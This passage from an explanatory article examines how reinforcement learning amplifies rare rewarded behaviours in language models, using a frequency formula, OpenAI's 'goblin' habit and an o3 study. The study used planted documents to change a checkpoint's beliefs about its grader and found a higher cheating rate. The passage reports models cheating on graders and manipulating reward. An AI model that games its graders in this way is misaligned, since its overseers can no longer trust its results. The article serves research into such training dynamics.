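where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in reward and κη is a constant for the training method. Advantages average zero over all attempts. If the behaviour earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives, Ā is therefore (1 − π)g, and the change is proportional to π(1 − π)g. As with the agent that seldom tried manipulating its reward, the change is small while the behaviour is rare.

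A rewarded habit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. This might be why the goblins did not seem alarming at first, although nobody has fitted the formula to OpenAI's data. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. It reports that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was useful for predicting its frequency afterwards, and that also using the behaviour's reward advantage improved the predictions.

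### Checkpoints, case histories and cause

In the o3 study, the researchers chose which belief each copy would acquire, so the difference between 87 and 9 per cent is good evidence that the documents changed the late checkpoint's behaviour. The controls make a change of belief about the grader the most likely reason. The researchers did not assign different amounts of reinforcement learning in this way; the late checkpoint had trained for longer in the same run. Something in the extra training probably increased its response to the grader, but this could have been flawed graders that rewarded cheating, practice at reasoning about tests, or a general gain in ability. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to continue training from the early checkpoint several times with different graders.

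OpenAI investigated the goblin habit after it had spread, searching many reward signals and finding one that fitted. Such a search can find a signal that merely accompanies the real cause, but the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses makes this reward a much better candidate than one picked by correlation alone. The investigation has an advantage over the o3 study because it concerns the ordinary behaviour of released models, with no fictional documents. It could also point to a specific reward that developers could remove.

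Researchers can test the explanation in a case history by changing the suspected cause and training the model again. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, described how the company Goodfire did this with Olmo's openly available training data and tools. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes. OpenAI could investigate the goblin habit by training four small models from the same starting point, one for each combination of the Nerdy reward being present or absent and creature words being present or absent in the fine-tuning data. If mentions of goblins spread with the reward even when the data contained no creature words, the habit could spread without the model's earlier outputs returning as training data. If they spread much further when both were present, that would be the first direct evidence that the model's own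 outputs had strengthened the habit.
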